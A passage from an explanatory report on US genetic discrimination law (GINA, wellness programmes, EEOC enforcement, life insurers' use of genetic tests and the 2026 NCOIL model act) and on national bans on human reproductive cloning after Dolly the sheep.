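The Act does not cover employers with fewer than 15 staff, the US military, or companies selling life, disability or long-term care insurance. A summary by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* (2025), still listed these gaps in December 2025. Workers also cannot bring a claim under GINA for "disparate impact", meaning harm from a rule that looks neutral but falls more heavily on people with a particular genetic trait. Congress left that question to a commission that was to begin work in 2014.

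### Before and after a diagnosis

GINA protects people from decisions based on predictions about their health, but not from decisions based on a disease they already have. Suppose Anna, who is 38, works for a haulage company with 200 employees and has health cover through her job. Her mother had breast cancer, and a test finds that Anna carries a variant of the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises her risk of the disease.

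At this point GINA covers both facts. Her employer may not ask about her mother or the test. If her manager hears the news from a colleague, the law bars him from considering it when he chooses a new depot supervisor. The health insurer may not raise her contribution or treat the variant as a pre-existing condition.

Eight years later Anna develops breast cancer. In the Act's terms the disease has "manifested", so her employer does not violate GINA by using or disclosing information about it, even though the cancer has a genetic basis. She has to rely on other laws. The ADA may protect her job if the cancer or its treatment counts as a disability, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 stops health insurers from charging her more because she is ill. The Affordable Care Act did not exist when GINA passed, so a woman buying her own insurance in 2009 could have lost her protection from her insurer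 when she developed the disease.

The variant remains genetic information after the diagnosis. If Anna recovers, her manager may not deny her the supervisor's job because BRCA1 makes a second cancer more likely. Her cancer also becomes part of her relatives' family history, so if her brother drives for the same company, the manager may not hold her illness against him.

Similarly, GINA lets a group health insurer raise an employer's premium because a member of the group has become ill, but the insurer may not raise it further because the member's son, who is on the same plan, may have inherited the risk.

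In *Darby v. Childvine* (2020), a federal appeals court let a woman who had lost her job after a double mastectomy pursue a disability claim under the ADA. She had a BRCA1 mutation and abnormal cell growth, but no cancer. The court did not treat the mutation alone as a disability, so GINA is still the main protection for healthy carriers.

### The warehouse DNA test

The most famous case under GINA arose from a workplace investigation, not from concern about disease. In 2012 somebody began repeatedly defecating in a Georgia warehouse where Atlas Logistics stored groceries, and the company had to destroy stock at least once. Its loss prevention manager compared the incidents with work schedules and drew up a list of suspects. A laboratory took cheek swabs from two of them, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, and found that neither man's DNA matched the feces.

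They complained to the EEOC, which closed the case within a month because it could not conclude that Atlas had broken the law. They then sued. The laboratory had measured the lengths of stretches of DNA between genes. These lengths differ greatly from person to person but do not show whether someone is prone to a disease. Atlas argued that Congress had meant "genetic information" to cover only disease risk.

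In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia rejected the argument that identity tests fall outside GINA. The Act defines a genetic test as an analysis of human DNA that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes, and the company's expert had accepted that the test in this case did so. The judge also relied on the Act's exception for forensic laboratories, reasoning that Congress would not have needed to let them keep identity profiles of their staff if the Act did not cover identity tests.

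In June 2015 a jury awarded the men $475,000 for emotional distress and $1.75 million in punitive damages, according to the law firm Mintz's briefing *Jury Hits Employer With $2.2 Million Verdict For GINA Violations* (2015). Neither had lost his job or any pay. But GINA adopts the damages limits in other civil rights law, and Dickinson Law's *$2.25 million judgment dumped on employer for failing to comply with GINA* (2015) reports that Atlas asked the court to apply a cap of $300,000 per man, or $600,000 in all.

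The polygraph Act would have treated Atlas more leniently. The company had a specific incident, a loss and a short list of people with access, so it might lawfully have asked one of them to take a polygraph if it had good grounds to suspect him. GINA has no exemption for investigating misconduct, although a DNA match is far better evidence than a polygraph chart. A commentary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, praised the ruling but thought the ban on acquiring genetic information "perhaps even broader than legislators anticipated". Lawmakers risk such breadth when they write a rule before they have seen the practice, because they have few real cases to test the wording against. The Office of Compliance (2018), which handled workplace complaints from congressional staff, observed that courts have not always read the definitions the same way.

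### When is an answer voluntary?

The most fiercely disputed issue in GINA's text has been wellness programmes, in which employers offer health checks and questionnaires to try to cut medical costs. Staff may give genetic information to such a programme if they agree voluntarily and in writing, and the employer may see only combined results that identify nobody. But employers often reward people who take part or charge those who don't, and a large enough charge makes taking part less than voluntary.

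In May 2016 the EEOC issued rules that let employers attach a reward or penalty of up to 30% of the cost of individual health cover to a worker's answers to health questions, and the same amount to a spouse's answers about their own illnesses. On a plan costing $6,000 a year, that is up to $1,800 each. The spouse's answers raised a question under GINA because the Act counts a spouse as family. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued that October, arguing that people facing such a penalty could not answer voluntarily.

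While the case was pending, Representative Virginia Foxx introduced H.R. 1313, the Preserving Employee Wellness Programs Act, in March 2017. The bill would have treated a wellness programme as complying with GINA and the ADA if it met the limits in health insurance law. Genetics organisations feared that employers could then charge staff for withholding family history or refusing a genetic test. A House committee approved the bill by 22 to 17, but the full House never voted on it.

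In August 2017 a federal judge ruled for AARP in *AARP v. EEOC*. He found that the EEOC had borrowed the 30% figure from insurance rules with a different purpose and had not explained why a penalty of that size left the choice voluntary. He later struck down the incentive rules, effective January 2019. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only trivial incentives, such as a water bottle, but it withdrew the proposal the next month.

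The judge did not say what size of incentive would be acceptable, and workers who sue have had to prove that their employer obtained genetic information at all. Chicago charged city employees $50 a month for staying out of its wellness programme, and another $50 for a spouse. In *Burris v. City of Chicago* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for the city without deciding the question of consent. The two remaining plaintiffs had no evidence that the city had obtained anything beyond blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, which are not genetic information. They had also failed to respond to the city's motion, so the ruling does little to settle how large a charge may be.

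### Complaints and lawsuits

A worker who wants to bring a claim under GINA must first file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC. The agency received 201 charges that included a GINA claim in fiscal year 2010, the first year of enforcement, and 361 in 2023, according to EEOC (2025). It received 29,160 charges of disability discrimination in 2023. The EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) reports the outcomes of GINA charges over five years.

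| Fiscal year | GINA charges filed | GINA charges closed | Closed with merit | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 238 | 248 | 38 | $0.8 million |
| 2017 | 206 | 267 | 55 | $0.7 million |
| 2018 | 220 | 288 | 45 | $0.4 million |
| 2019 | 209 | 284 | 36 | $0.4 million |
| 2020 | 440 | 263 | 81 | $0.5 million |

"Closed with merit" means that the worker got a settlement or other benefit, or that the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe the complaint. About a fifth of closed charges ended this way, or roughly 50 a year nationwide. Payments totaled $2.8 million over five years, out of more than $1.7 billion for all kinds of discrimination. These figures overstate genetic cases because they include charges in which GINA is only one of several claims. The pandemic may explain part of the jump in 2020, because GINA stops an employer from asking whether a worker's relatives are ill.

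The EEOC rarely sues under GINA. Two of the 111 lawsuits it filed in fiscal year 2024 included a GINA claim, judging by the percentages in Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024*. The next year it filed only 93 suits of any kind, a ten-year low, according to *Frozen Pipeline* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Seyfarth.

The EEOC's suits over genetic information have mostly concerned questions about family medical history rather than DNA tests. Founders Pavilion, a nursing centre, paid $370,000 in 2014 to settle a case that included claims that it had asked job applicants for this history. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General paid $1 million over medical examinations for warehouse jobs in Alabama, in which 498 applicants had to disclose any cancer, diabetes or heart disease among their relatives. The company stopped the examinations after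 the EEOC sued.

In 2024 the EEOC settled a case in which an employer had allegedly sought out people with a costly genetic condition, rather than avoiding them as Congress had feared. The agency alleged that Factor One Source Pharmacy, a supplier of expensive haemophilia drugs, asked applicants whether they or their children had the disease because it wanted employees who would also be customers, and then dismissed employees who bought their medicine elsewhere.

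Illinois has made its own rule much easier to enforce. Its Genetic Information Privacy Act dates from 1998 and lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue. Workers don't have to go to the EEOC first, and they can claim $2,500 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one without proving a loss. If the 498 Dollar General applicants had been in Illinois and each had proved a negligent violation, the company would have owed them about $1.2 million. Its actual settlement was smaller and also covered applicants it had rejected over their eyesight or blood pressure.

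The Illinois law produced few cases against employers until 2023, when lawyers began filing many class actions, typically over family history questions in medical examinations for new staff. Kerry Branson and Shelley Dotson sued the machinery maker Caterpillar that year after receiving conditional offers for jobs handling materials. *Branson v. Caterpillar, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out the broad right to sue on which they relied. As with the Massachusetts lie detector notice, lawyers began to use a decades-old rule once they saw that each applicant could claim a fixed sum.

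### Whether the law reduced fear

Laws against genetic discrimination can only reassure people who know about them. In 2010 the health departments of Connecticut, Michigan, Ohio and Oregon asked adults about such laws, and fewer than one in five knew of any. In 2013 the American Medical Association's science council concluded that many doctors and patients were still unaware of the protections.

The Jackson Laboratory's *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* (2024), a genetics research institute's guide for clinicians, cites research suggesting that the protections "might ease concerns" for some patients. That is a modest claim for a law meant to remove a barrier to testing. Telling patients about GINA can also give them a new worry, since an honest explanation includes the kinds of insurance it doesn't cover. Although many more people take genetic tests now than in 2008, this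 isn't evidence that fear fell, because the tests have also become much cheaper and more useful.

### Deterrence or nothing to deter

The low number of complaints might mean that GINA deterred employers and insurers, or that few of them wanted genetic information anyway. Genetic tests have become far cheaper since 2008, and no employer is known to have used them to choose staff. GINA now plainly prohibits programmes like the railway's, and a lawyer would tell any company considering one about the warehouse verdict.

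But such programmes were just as hard to find before the Act. In 13 years, campaigners with a strong incentive to document them found one railway, one laboratory and a collection of unverified stories. Many states already had their own laws, which may have deterred some employers. Still, most employers had little to gain. A variant that raises the risk of cancer at 60 is of little use to a company deciding whom to hire for the next three years.

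Health insurers had a stronger motive, at least when selling cover to individuals, because they pay for a customer's future illnesses. Since 2014, though, the Affordable Care Act has stopped them from turning away people who are already ill or charging them more. An insurer that must accept a customer with cancer at the standard price gains nothing by refusing one who might develop it. Any effect of GINA on these insurers is therefore hard to separate from that of the later law.

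Complaints are also a poor measure of violations. The railway's workers did not know about the genetic test until one worker's wife discovered it, and an applicant who has never heard of GINA will answer a question about her father's heart without objecting. Dollar General asked such questions of 498 people seeking jobs at its Alabama warehouses, which is more than the number of GINA charges the EEOC received nationwide in 2023.

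The evidence suggests that few employers would have used DNA tests to pick workers even without a law. Asking about family medical history, however, seems to have been common, and the law has only partly stopped it. Employers' doctors had long asked such questions, and some were still asking them 15 years after Congress banned them. Life insurers, which GINA never covered, offer the closest comparison for what health insurers would have done without a law.

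## Genetic tests and life insurance

GINA protects Anna, the haulage worker who carries a BRCA1 variant, from genetic discrimination by her employer and her health insurer, but it does not cover life insurance, which she might want so that her family could pay off the mortgage after her death. In most US states, a life insurer may use the test result in her medical records to charge her more or turn her down. Disability insurers, which replace the income of people too ill to work, and long-term care insurers, which pay for help with daily living, have much the same freedom.

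### Why GINA left a gap

Some of the bills that Congress considered before GINA covered life insurers. Anya Prince, a University of Iowa law professor who tracks these laws, said so in November 2025 testimony to a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state lawmakers that writes model laws for states to copy (NCOIL, *Life Insurance & Financial Planning Committee Draft Minutes*, 2025).

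Insurers and patient groups explain the omission differently in NCOIL's *Life Insurance & Financial Planning Committee Interim Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2026). Jill Rickard of the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, said Congress left out life and long-term care insurers because they cannot change their rates. A health insurer resets its prices every year, while a life insurer sets one price for a policy that may run for 50 years. She also said that life insurance is voluntary and health insurance is essential. Lisa Schlager of FORCE, a charity for people with hereditary cancer risks, said patient groups had wanted life and long-term care insurance in the bill, but removing them was the only way to overcome the industry's opposition.

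Both accounts may be true, since insurers could have opposed the bill because they cannot reprice existing policies. But Rickard's reason fits long-term care insurance badly, because American insurers have often raised premiums on existing long-term care policies with regulators' approval.

The gap left the matter to the states. *The Problems with Patchwork* (Anderson, Lewis and Prince, 2021) surveyed all 50 and found that half had no rule on genetic information for life, disability or long-term care insurance. Twenty-one states regulated life insurers' use of genetic information, but most of those rules were weak. Eleven required the applicant's informed consent, and seven let insurers use the information if they had actuarial grounds, meaning statistics that link it to a higher risk. Only Florida banned its use in life insurance outright.

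Consent gives applicants little control, because an insurer can decline to process the application of anyone who refuses. Prince (2025), in written evidence to NCOIL, quoted a medical release form with this warning.

Life insurers say they do not order genetic tests and only read what doctors have already recorded. But patients need a risky variant noted in their charts before a health insurer will pay for preventive measures such as extra screening, the American Society of Human Genetics explained in a February 2026 letter to the National Council of Insurance Legislators. The health insurer is not allowed to hold the variant against the patient, but a life insurer can read the same record.

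It therefore matters whether someone buys life insurance before or after a genetic test. If Anna had bought her policy before taking the test, the insurer could not have raised her premium afterwards. Deborah VanDommelen, a medical director speaking for the ACLI, advised people to arrange life insurance before considering genetic testing. That is sound advice for a healthy 30-year-old, but it is little use to someone whose doctor wants a test soon.

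### How adverse selection raises premiums

Insurers mainly object that a ban would lead to adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk buy more cover than others do. An insurer that cannot identify these people has to charge everyone more. The industry instead proposes "information symmetry", meaning that the insurer should know whatever the applicant knows. Rickard (2026), in a letter to NCOIL, called this essential to fair pricing and stable markets.

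Suppose 10,000 people aged 40 each want $100,000 of life cover for one year. Of these, 9,900 have a 0.2% chance of dying that year. The other 100 carry a variant that raises the chance to 1%, and they all know it from a genetic test. To keep the sums simple, the insurer has no costs besides claims and makes no profit.

| Situation | Claims paid | Policies of $100,000 sold | Price per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
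| Insurer sees the results | $2.08 million | 10,000 | $200, or $1,000 for carriers |
| Insurer cannot see them, and everyone buys the same | $2.08 million | 10,000 | $208 |
| Insurer cannot see them, and carriers buy five times as much | $2.48 million | 10,400 | $238 |
| The same, and 1,900 other customers leave | $2.10 million | 8,500 | $247 |

In the second row, 9,900 people pay $8 more so that 100 people can pay $792 less. This is a subsidy, which a legislature might well think fair. Adverse selection starts in the third row. Carriers can buy cover for $208 that costs the insurer $1,000 to provide, so they buy more of it, and the price rises to $238. Some healthy customers then decide the cover is no longer worth the money and leave, which pushes the price up again.

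The result depends heavily on how many people know their risk. If only 20 of the 100 carriers had taken a test, and only those 20 bought five times as much insurance, the price would be about $214 under a ban and $206 if the insurer could see their results. The ban would raise premiums by about 4%, compared with 19% when all the carriers know.

### How large the effect is

Actuaries have done the same kind of calculation with real mortality data, and Prince summarised three of their studies for NCOIL. In a British study, Macdonald and Yu predicted that premiums would rise by about 1% or less if insurers could not use genetic tests. In 2018, the US Society of Actuaries estimated a rise of 4% to 8%. Ron Howard predicted 12% in a 2014 report for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, written before Canada passed its ban.

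Much of this spread comes from the models' assumptions about buyers. Howard assumed that 75% of people with a bad result would buy policies worth ten times the average. Prince thinks this implausible, because few people can afford that much insurance and insurers would still see applicants' age, illnesses and family history. A review she wrote with an actuary, an economist and others found no agreement on how test results change what people buy. The studies that did find an effect were small and covered diseases that carriers are very likely to get and can do little to prevent.

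The damage that the higher estimates imply has not appeared in actual markets, though each market is an imperfect test. Britain has restricted insurers' use of genetic results since 2001 with no sign of a crisis. VanDommelen replied that British home buyers must have life insurance to get a mortgage, which brings many healthy people into the pool. British law does not require this, but many borrowers do buy cover with a mortgage, which would weaken adverse selection. The British rules also let insurers ask about one disease on large policies, so they do not show how a complete ban would work.

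Canada and Florida have stricter rules, but theirs are newer. VanDommelen said that life insurance prices in Canada had risen by as much as 20% since 2017, but conceded that the law might not be the only cause. Schlager said that Florida's rates had grown more slowly than the 6% to 8% typical elsewhere, and took this as an early sign that the ban had done no harm. Neither figure separates the law's effect from other influences on prices. Rickard raised a stronger objection to the Florida data, which is that most people who bought policies there after 2020 will not die for decades, so insurers would learn of a mistake long after making it.

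Bans could also do good by removing a reason to avoid testing. Prince cited a large genome study in which 13% of the people who declined to take part gave discrimination as a reason. Rickard cited a 2023 survey in which fewer than 0.1% of respondents mentioned life insurance, unprompted, as a reason to avoid a test their doctor had recommended. Both figures can be right because Prince's covers only people who had already refused whole-genome research, while Rickard's covers everyone surveyed and leaves out people who would have mentioned insurance if asked. The fear seems to be rare overall but decisive for some of the people who have it. One patient interviewed for *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting* called the prospect of losing life cover "almost scarier than having cancer."

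### Where other lawmakers drew the line

Florida, Britain, Canada and Australia have all restricted life insurers, by quite different means.

| Place | Form of the rule | Results insurers may use | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | State statute, 2020 | None, unless they form part of a diagnosis | No end date |
| Britain | Code agreed with insurers, 2018 | Huntington's disease, on life policies above £500,000 | No end date, with regular reviews |
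| Canada | Federal criminal statute, 2017 | Only those an applicant agrees in writing to share | No end date |
| Australia | Industry moratorium, 2019 | Those of applicants for more than A$500,000 of life cover | Until a statutory ban takes effect |

Florida's law passed both chambers by a combined vote of 152 to 4. It covers life, long-term care and disability income insurers, and was still in force when NCOIL debated the subject in 2026. Insurers may not ask for genetic information, and InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say* reports that they may not act on results that applicants volunteer. VanDommelen thought this was a mistake. For example, a man whose mother has Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of colon cancer, may test negative and want his insurer to know. A Florida insurer would have to ignore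 that result and set his price based on his mother's illness.

In Britain, the government and the Association of British Insurers signed the current Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance in 2018, replacing earlier agreements that went back to 2001. Insurers promise never to require a predictive test, one taken before symptoms appear. They may ask for the result of an earlier test only if it was for Huntington's disease and the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life cover. Huntington's is treated differently because nearly everyone who inherits the faulty gene develops the disease, usually in middle age, and doctors cannot prevent it. A result therefore predicts when a person will die far better than a BRCA1 variant does. Applicants may also volunteer a favourable result. Insurers that break the code commit no crime, but the government can threaten legislation if they do.

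The financial limit reduces adverse selection. If the carriers in the numerical example could hide their results only on cover up to $200,000, the price for everyone would be about $216 instead of $238. Prince proposed such a limit to NCOIL as a compromise, and ASHG also raised the idea.

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a criminal offence to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. The maximum penalty is a fine of C$1 million and five years in prison. Members of Parliament passed the Act against the wishes of the cabinet, which thought it unconstitutional because the provinces regulate insurance contracts. The Act covers tests taken to find the cause of an existing condition as well as predictive ones (Carrier Management, 2018). An insurer may still ask about the condition itself.

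Quebec challenged the Act, and the province's Court of Appeal ruled it unconstitutional in 2018. The federal government sided with Quebec, so a patients' group, the Canadian Coalition for Genetic Fairness, had to defend the law before the Supreme Court of Canada. In July 2020 the court upheld it by five votes to four, without ruling on adverse selection. The majority saw the law's purpose as preventing harms such as discrimination and threats to health, which criminal law may address. The four dissenters saw it as regulating contracts, which is a provincial matter.

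Australia began with self-regulation. In 2019 the Financial Services Council, the insurers' trade body, introduced a moratorium under which life insurers agreed not to ask for genetic test results on policies below set limits. None of the 30 Australian general practitioners interviewed for *GP perspectives on genomics in primary care* reported knowing of the moratorium. One said that a young professional should arrange income protection insurance before taking a test. In September 2024 the government announced that it would replace the moratorium with a statutory ban, and in November 2025 it put a bill before parliament.

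All of these rules let insurers ask about family history, which GINA treats as genetic information. Insurers can therefore lawfully use it as a cruder substitute for a genetic test. Carriers from affected families can also hide less of their risk, which may be part of why premiums have not jumped.

### The model law of 2026

In the United States, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) tried to settle the question for all the states at once with a model law, sponsored by Representative Brenda Carter of Michigan and based on a Tennessee law. An NCOIL committee first raised the subject in April 2025 and debated it for a year.

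NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Life Insurers’ Use of Genetic Information* (2025), the October draft, has four main provisions:

- An insurer may not cancel a policy "based solely" on genetic information.
- It may not require a genetic test as a condition of cover or price.
- It needs written consent to obtain or use genetic data.
- It may still use genetic information in an applicant's medical record when deciding whether to offer cover and at what price.

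The first three provisions would change very little. Eric DuPont, also speaking for the ACLI, told the committee that insurers never reassess a policy after selling it and that he knew of none that requested genetic tests. Consent is already standard in applications. The fourth provision protects the practice that patients complain about. Carter said that the model essentially codified current practice and that she had not seen enough evidence to justify a ban.

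Insurers supported it. The ACLI argued that genetic information is no different in kind from blood pressure, which insurers have always considered. Some legislators agreed, including Senator George Lang of Ohio, who has advanced colon cancer and carries the Lynch syndrome variant. He thought insurers had a right to know about a risk like his.

The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) proposed changing the model to bar insurers from denying cover or setting premiums on the basis of test results "in whole or in part", though they could still consider family history and diagnosed disease. Its main scientific argument was that estimates of genetic risk can be badly wrong. Doctors once believed that variants in the CDH1 gene gave carriers up to an 80% chance of stomach cancer, but a 2024 study put the figure at 10% or less. An applicant whom an insurer rejected because of the old figure would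 have had no way of knowing. Rickard answered that insurers must file actuarial data with state regulators to show that their rates are fair. These filings allow some scrutiny of rates, but they do not tell an applicant how the company interpreted her variant.

Prince objected to the word "solely", which lets an insurer act on a genetic result as long as it has another reason. She also thought the definition of genetic information was too narrow, because it covers only variants linked to disease. Researchers are developing polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, for traits such as smoking and appetite for risk. Life insurers could be interested in these scores, and some would fall outside the model's definition.

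The committee adopted the model without objection on 17 April 2026, according to NCOIL's *Life Insurance & Financial Planning Committee Draft Minutes* (2026). A New Hampshire senator had tried to remove the fourth provision, but he was not on the committee and could not propose amendments. On 19 April the executive committee approved the model in a package of routine business, according to NCOIL's *Executive Committee Draft Minutes* (2026). The model has no legal force in a state until that state enacts it.

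In February 2026 Prince and Theresa Eckel, a law student, published *Genetic information in insurance* in the journal *Science*. According to the University of Iowa College of Law (2026), they argue that states need clearer and stronger laws against genetic discrimination by these insurers, and they set out questions for lawmakers to ask when drafting them. These questions matter because consent rules, actuarial exceptions and narrow definitions can each leave insurers' practice unchanged under a law that appears to protect people. On their map of state laws at the University of Iowa, the researchers tell the public not to be fooled by promising language.

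### Whether exclusions spread

In the United States, bans on using genetic information mostly don't cover areas where insurers organised against them. Congress has not extended GINA to life insurance in 18 years. Anderson and colleagues reported that 15 states had tried to legislate on life, disability or long-term care insurance since 2008, and that only four had succeeded.

Despite opposition, Florida banned life insurers from using genetic tests. Its legislators extended a rule that already applied to health insurers, and covered disability income insurance by deleting an exemption. But more than five years later, witnesses before the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) still described Florida as the only state with such a ban.

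The omission of life insurance from GINA has also become an argument against adding it. To get the Act passed, patient groups gave up on including life insurance, and in 2026 Rickard could tell legislators that Congress had deliberately left it out. Schlager feared that the model law would have the same effect in the states, because legislatures find it harder to forbid a practice they have formally permitted.

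The foreign rules are weaker evidence than they look that a ban in one area spreads to others. Britain, Canada and Australia have public health systems, so losing health cover was never the main fear there, and their lawmakers started with life insurance rather than extending a ban from a neighbouring area. Britain bargained with the life insurance industry, Canada's parliament overrode it, and Australia bargained for several years before proposing a ban. In New Zealand, a group of more than 100 clinicians, academics and others campaigned for a complete ban, according to *Genomics and Discrimination in New Zealand Health and Life Insurance*, but the insurance law that parliament passed in November 2024 only let the government regulate the matter later, after consultation.

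The American campaign continues. Prince found that a third of the states with actuarial rules had seen bills to strengthen them within four years, and she doubted that a model law preserving current practice would satisfy the demand for stronger rules. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7861* (2026) proposes a ban covering life, disability and long-term care insurers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026) would add a similar ban to the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act, and it had reached the Senate's second-reading calendar by February. Illinois insurers have a particular reason to resist, since employers now face class actions for fixed sums under that Act.

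## Human reproductive cloning

Life insurers fought bans on genetic tests because they were already using the results. Bans on cloning children met no such resistance because no business was doing it. Some countries already had a ban when the cloning of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, and others adopted one afterwards. Nobody has produced a confirmed cloned child, although scientists have known how to make cloned human embryos since 2013. These bans have the best compliance record of the four exclusions, but it is hard to show that the bans are the reason no child has been cloned.

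### How scientists cloned Dolly

Almost every cell in an animal contains all of the animal's genes, but cells specialise into skin, nerve, liver and other types as an embryo grows. Until the 1990s most biologists thought this specialisation was permanent. In *Dolly*, Griffin, who was assistant director of the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, describes how a lamb born there proved them wrong.

Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues took udder cells from a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe, grew them in a dish and then starved them for five days to stop them dividing. They also removed the chromosomes from unfertilised eggs of Scottish Blackface ewes. Electrical pulses fused an udder cell with each emptied egg and started the egg developing as if a sperm had fertilised it. The embryos spent six days in temporary host sheep. The team then moved the 29 that had developed normally into 13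 surrogates, and one ewe became pregnant. Dolly was born on 5 July 1996, and DNA tests matched her to the udder cells.

In *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) reported the births of Dolly and of lambs they had cloned from the cells of a fetus and an embryo.

| Source of the genes | Eggs fused with a cell | Embryos transferred | Ewes pregnant | Live lambs |
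|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult udder | 277 | 29 | 1 of 13 | 1 |
| Fetus | 172 | 40 | 5 of 16 | 3 |
| Embryo | 385 | 87 | 15 of 32 | 4 |

The 834 eggs produced eight lambs, one of which died within minutes. About 62% of the fetuses seen on ultrasound scans died before birth, compared with about 6% after natural mating.

### Two uses for a cloned embryo

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a woman's uterus so that she could give birth to a child with the same genes as the donor. Most of the political trouble came from research cloning, in which scientists keep the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys it. Stem cells can grow into any tissue, and those from an embryo cloned from a patient should not provoke her immune system, so researchers hoped to use them to repair her organs.

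Cloning for research and cloning to produce a baby involve the same laboratory work up to the fifth or sixth day. A law against cloned babies can therefore forbid making the embryo, which also ends the research, or forbid only placing it in a uterus. People who believe that an embryo is already a human being consider the second kind of law worse than no law, because it lets scientists create embryos but forbids them to let those embryos live.

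### How governments responded to Dolly

The British newspaper *The Observer* broke the news of Dolly on 23 February 1997. Nine days later President Clinton forbade federal agencies to support, fund or undertake the cloning of human beings, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President on Cloning* (1997). Restrictions already barred federal funding for most research on human embryos, but his officials thought their wording left loopholes for cloning. Clinton had no such control over private money, so he asked companies, universities and foundations to observe a voluntary moratorium while his bioethics commission studied the subject. Three weeks later the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, endorsed the idea in a letter, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997). In June the commission recommended a federal ban with a sunset clause of three to five years.

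In 1998 the Council of Europe, an organisation of states that promotes human rights, added a protocol on cloning to its convention on biomedicine. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of cloning rules in 30 countries, reports that the protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another, living or dead. "Identical" means having the same genes in the cell nucleus, because a clone also gets a little DNA from the egg. The protocol binds only the countries that ratify it and sets no penalties. It does not define "human being", so the Dutch government declared on signing that it understood the term to mean someone who had been born. Under that reading, the ban did not cover research cloning.

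Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 already required a licence to create an embryo in a laboratory. But Parliament had written it before Dolly and defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. A campaign group opposed to embryo research argued in court that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and in November 2001 a High Court judge agreed. No statute then clearly stopped anyone in Britain from trying to clone a baby, so Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act as an emergency measure within weeks. The House of Lords, then the highest court, later ruled that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along.

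Sweden and Finland had similar gaps in their laws because they regulated "fertilised" eggs. Canada avoided the problem in 2004 by making it a crime to create a human clone "by using any technique" and defining a clone by its genes. American bills usually named the procedure, whereas a definition like Canada's also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, much as the polygraph Act covers "any other similar device".

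A 1999 Israeli law prohibited human cloning for five years, and parliament has extended the moratorium more than once. The law also barred creating people from permanently modified reproductive cells. It let the health minister make exceptions to this second ban under certain conditions, but not to the ban on cloning.

The United Nations began work on a cloning treaty in December 2001. Every government opposed cloning babies, so a treaty banning only that looked easy to agree on, and France and Germany proposed one. The United States and Spain wanted to ban research cloning as well. In November 2003 the legal committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the decision for two years, and the General Assembly then cut the delay to one. In 2005 the Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a nonbinding declaration that calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity.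 Eighty-four countries voted for it, and Britain, India and South Korea voted against. The declaration's wording lets governments allow research cloning if they see no conflict with human dignity.

### Why Congress never passed a ban

The United States has no federal law against cloning a child, though it had pressed the United Nations for the strictest treaty. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history from The New Atlantis by opponents of all human cloning, describes a series of failed bills that began within days of the news about Dolly.

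Most Republicans in Congress supported bills that outlawed making a cloned embryo for any purpose. The House of Representatives passed one by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. Most Democrats preferred to outlaw only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a uterus. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed this in 1998, with a fine of $1 million and a ten-year sunset clause. A similar bill reached the House floor in 2007 and lost by 204 to 213. Its opponents called such measures "clone-and-kill" laws, because scientists would have to freeze or destroy every embryo they made.

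In 2001, one Republican proposed a compromise bill that would have outlawed cloning only when it was done with the intention of implanting the result. The bill, which also failed, would neither have required scientists to destroy embryos nor stopped them from doing so.

Both parties wanted to ban cloned babies, but each preferred no law to the other's. Republicans thought the narrow ban would officially approve the destruction of embryos, while Democrats thought the broad one would make criminals of scientists seeking cures. Holding out also carried little risk, because no scientist was close to producing a cloned baby. Congress did compromise on genetic discrimination, where supporters of GINA gave up on covering life insurance to get a bill passed.

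The Food and Drug Administration partly filled the gap in 1998, when it wrote to the boards that review medical research. It asserted that existing law already required its permission for any attempt to clone a human being, and said it would refuse permission because of unresolved safety questions. Congress has never confirmed this authority over cloning.

### How many places have a ban

No country has chosen to allow reproductive cloning. *Variations and voids* found that the 30 countries it covered either prohibited it or had no rule on it, and that seven had no national legislation on any kind of cloning. By 2005 more than 30 countries had banned all human cloning, according to The New Atlantis, and others, including Britain, had banned only the reproductive kind. In the many countries without a ban, cloning a child is technically lawful, though according to the survey, governments would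 probably react quickly if anybody tried.

Seventeen US states had bans on human reproductive cloning in 2015. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* lists seven that prohibited all human cloning and ten that prohibited only cloning to produce children. Most other states had no law on the subject.

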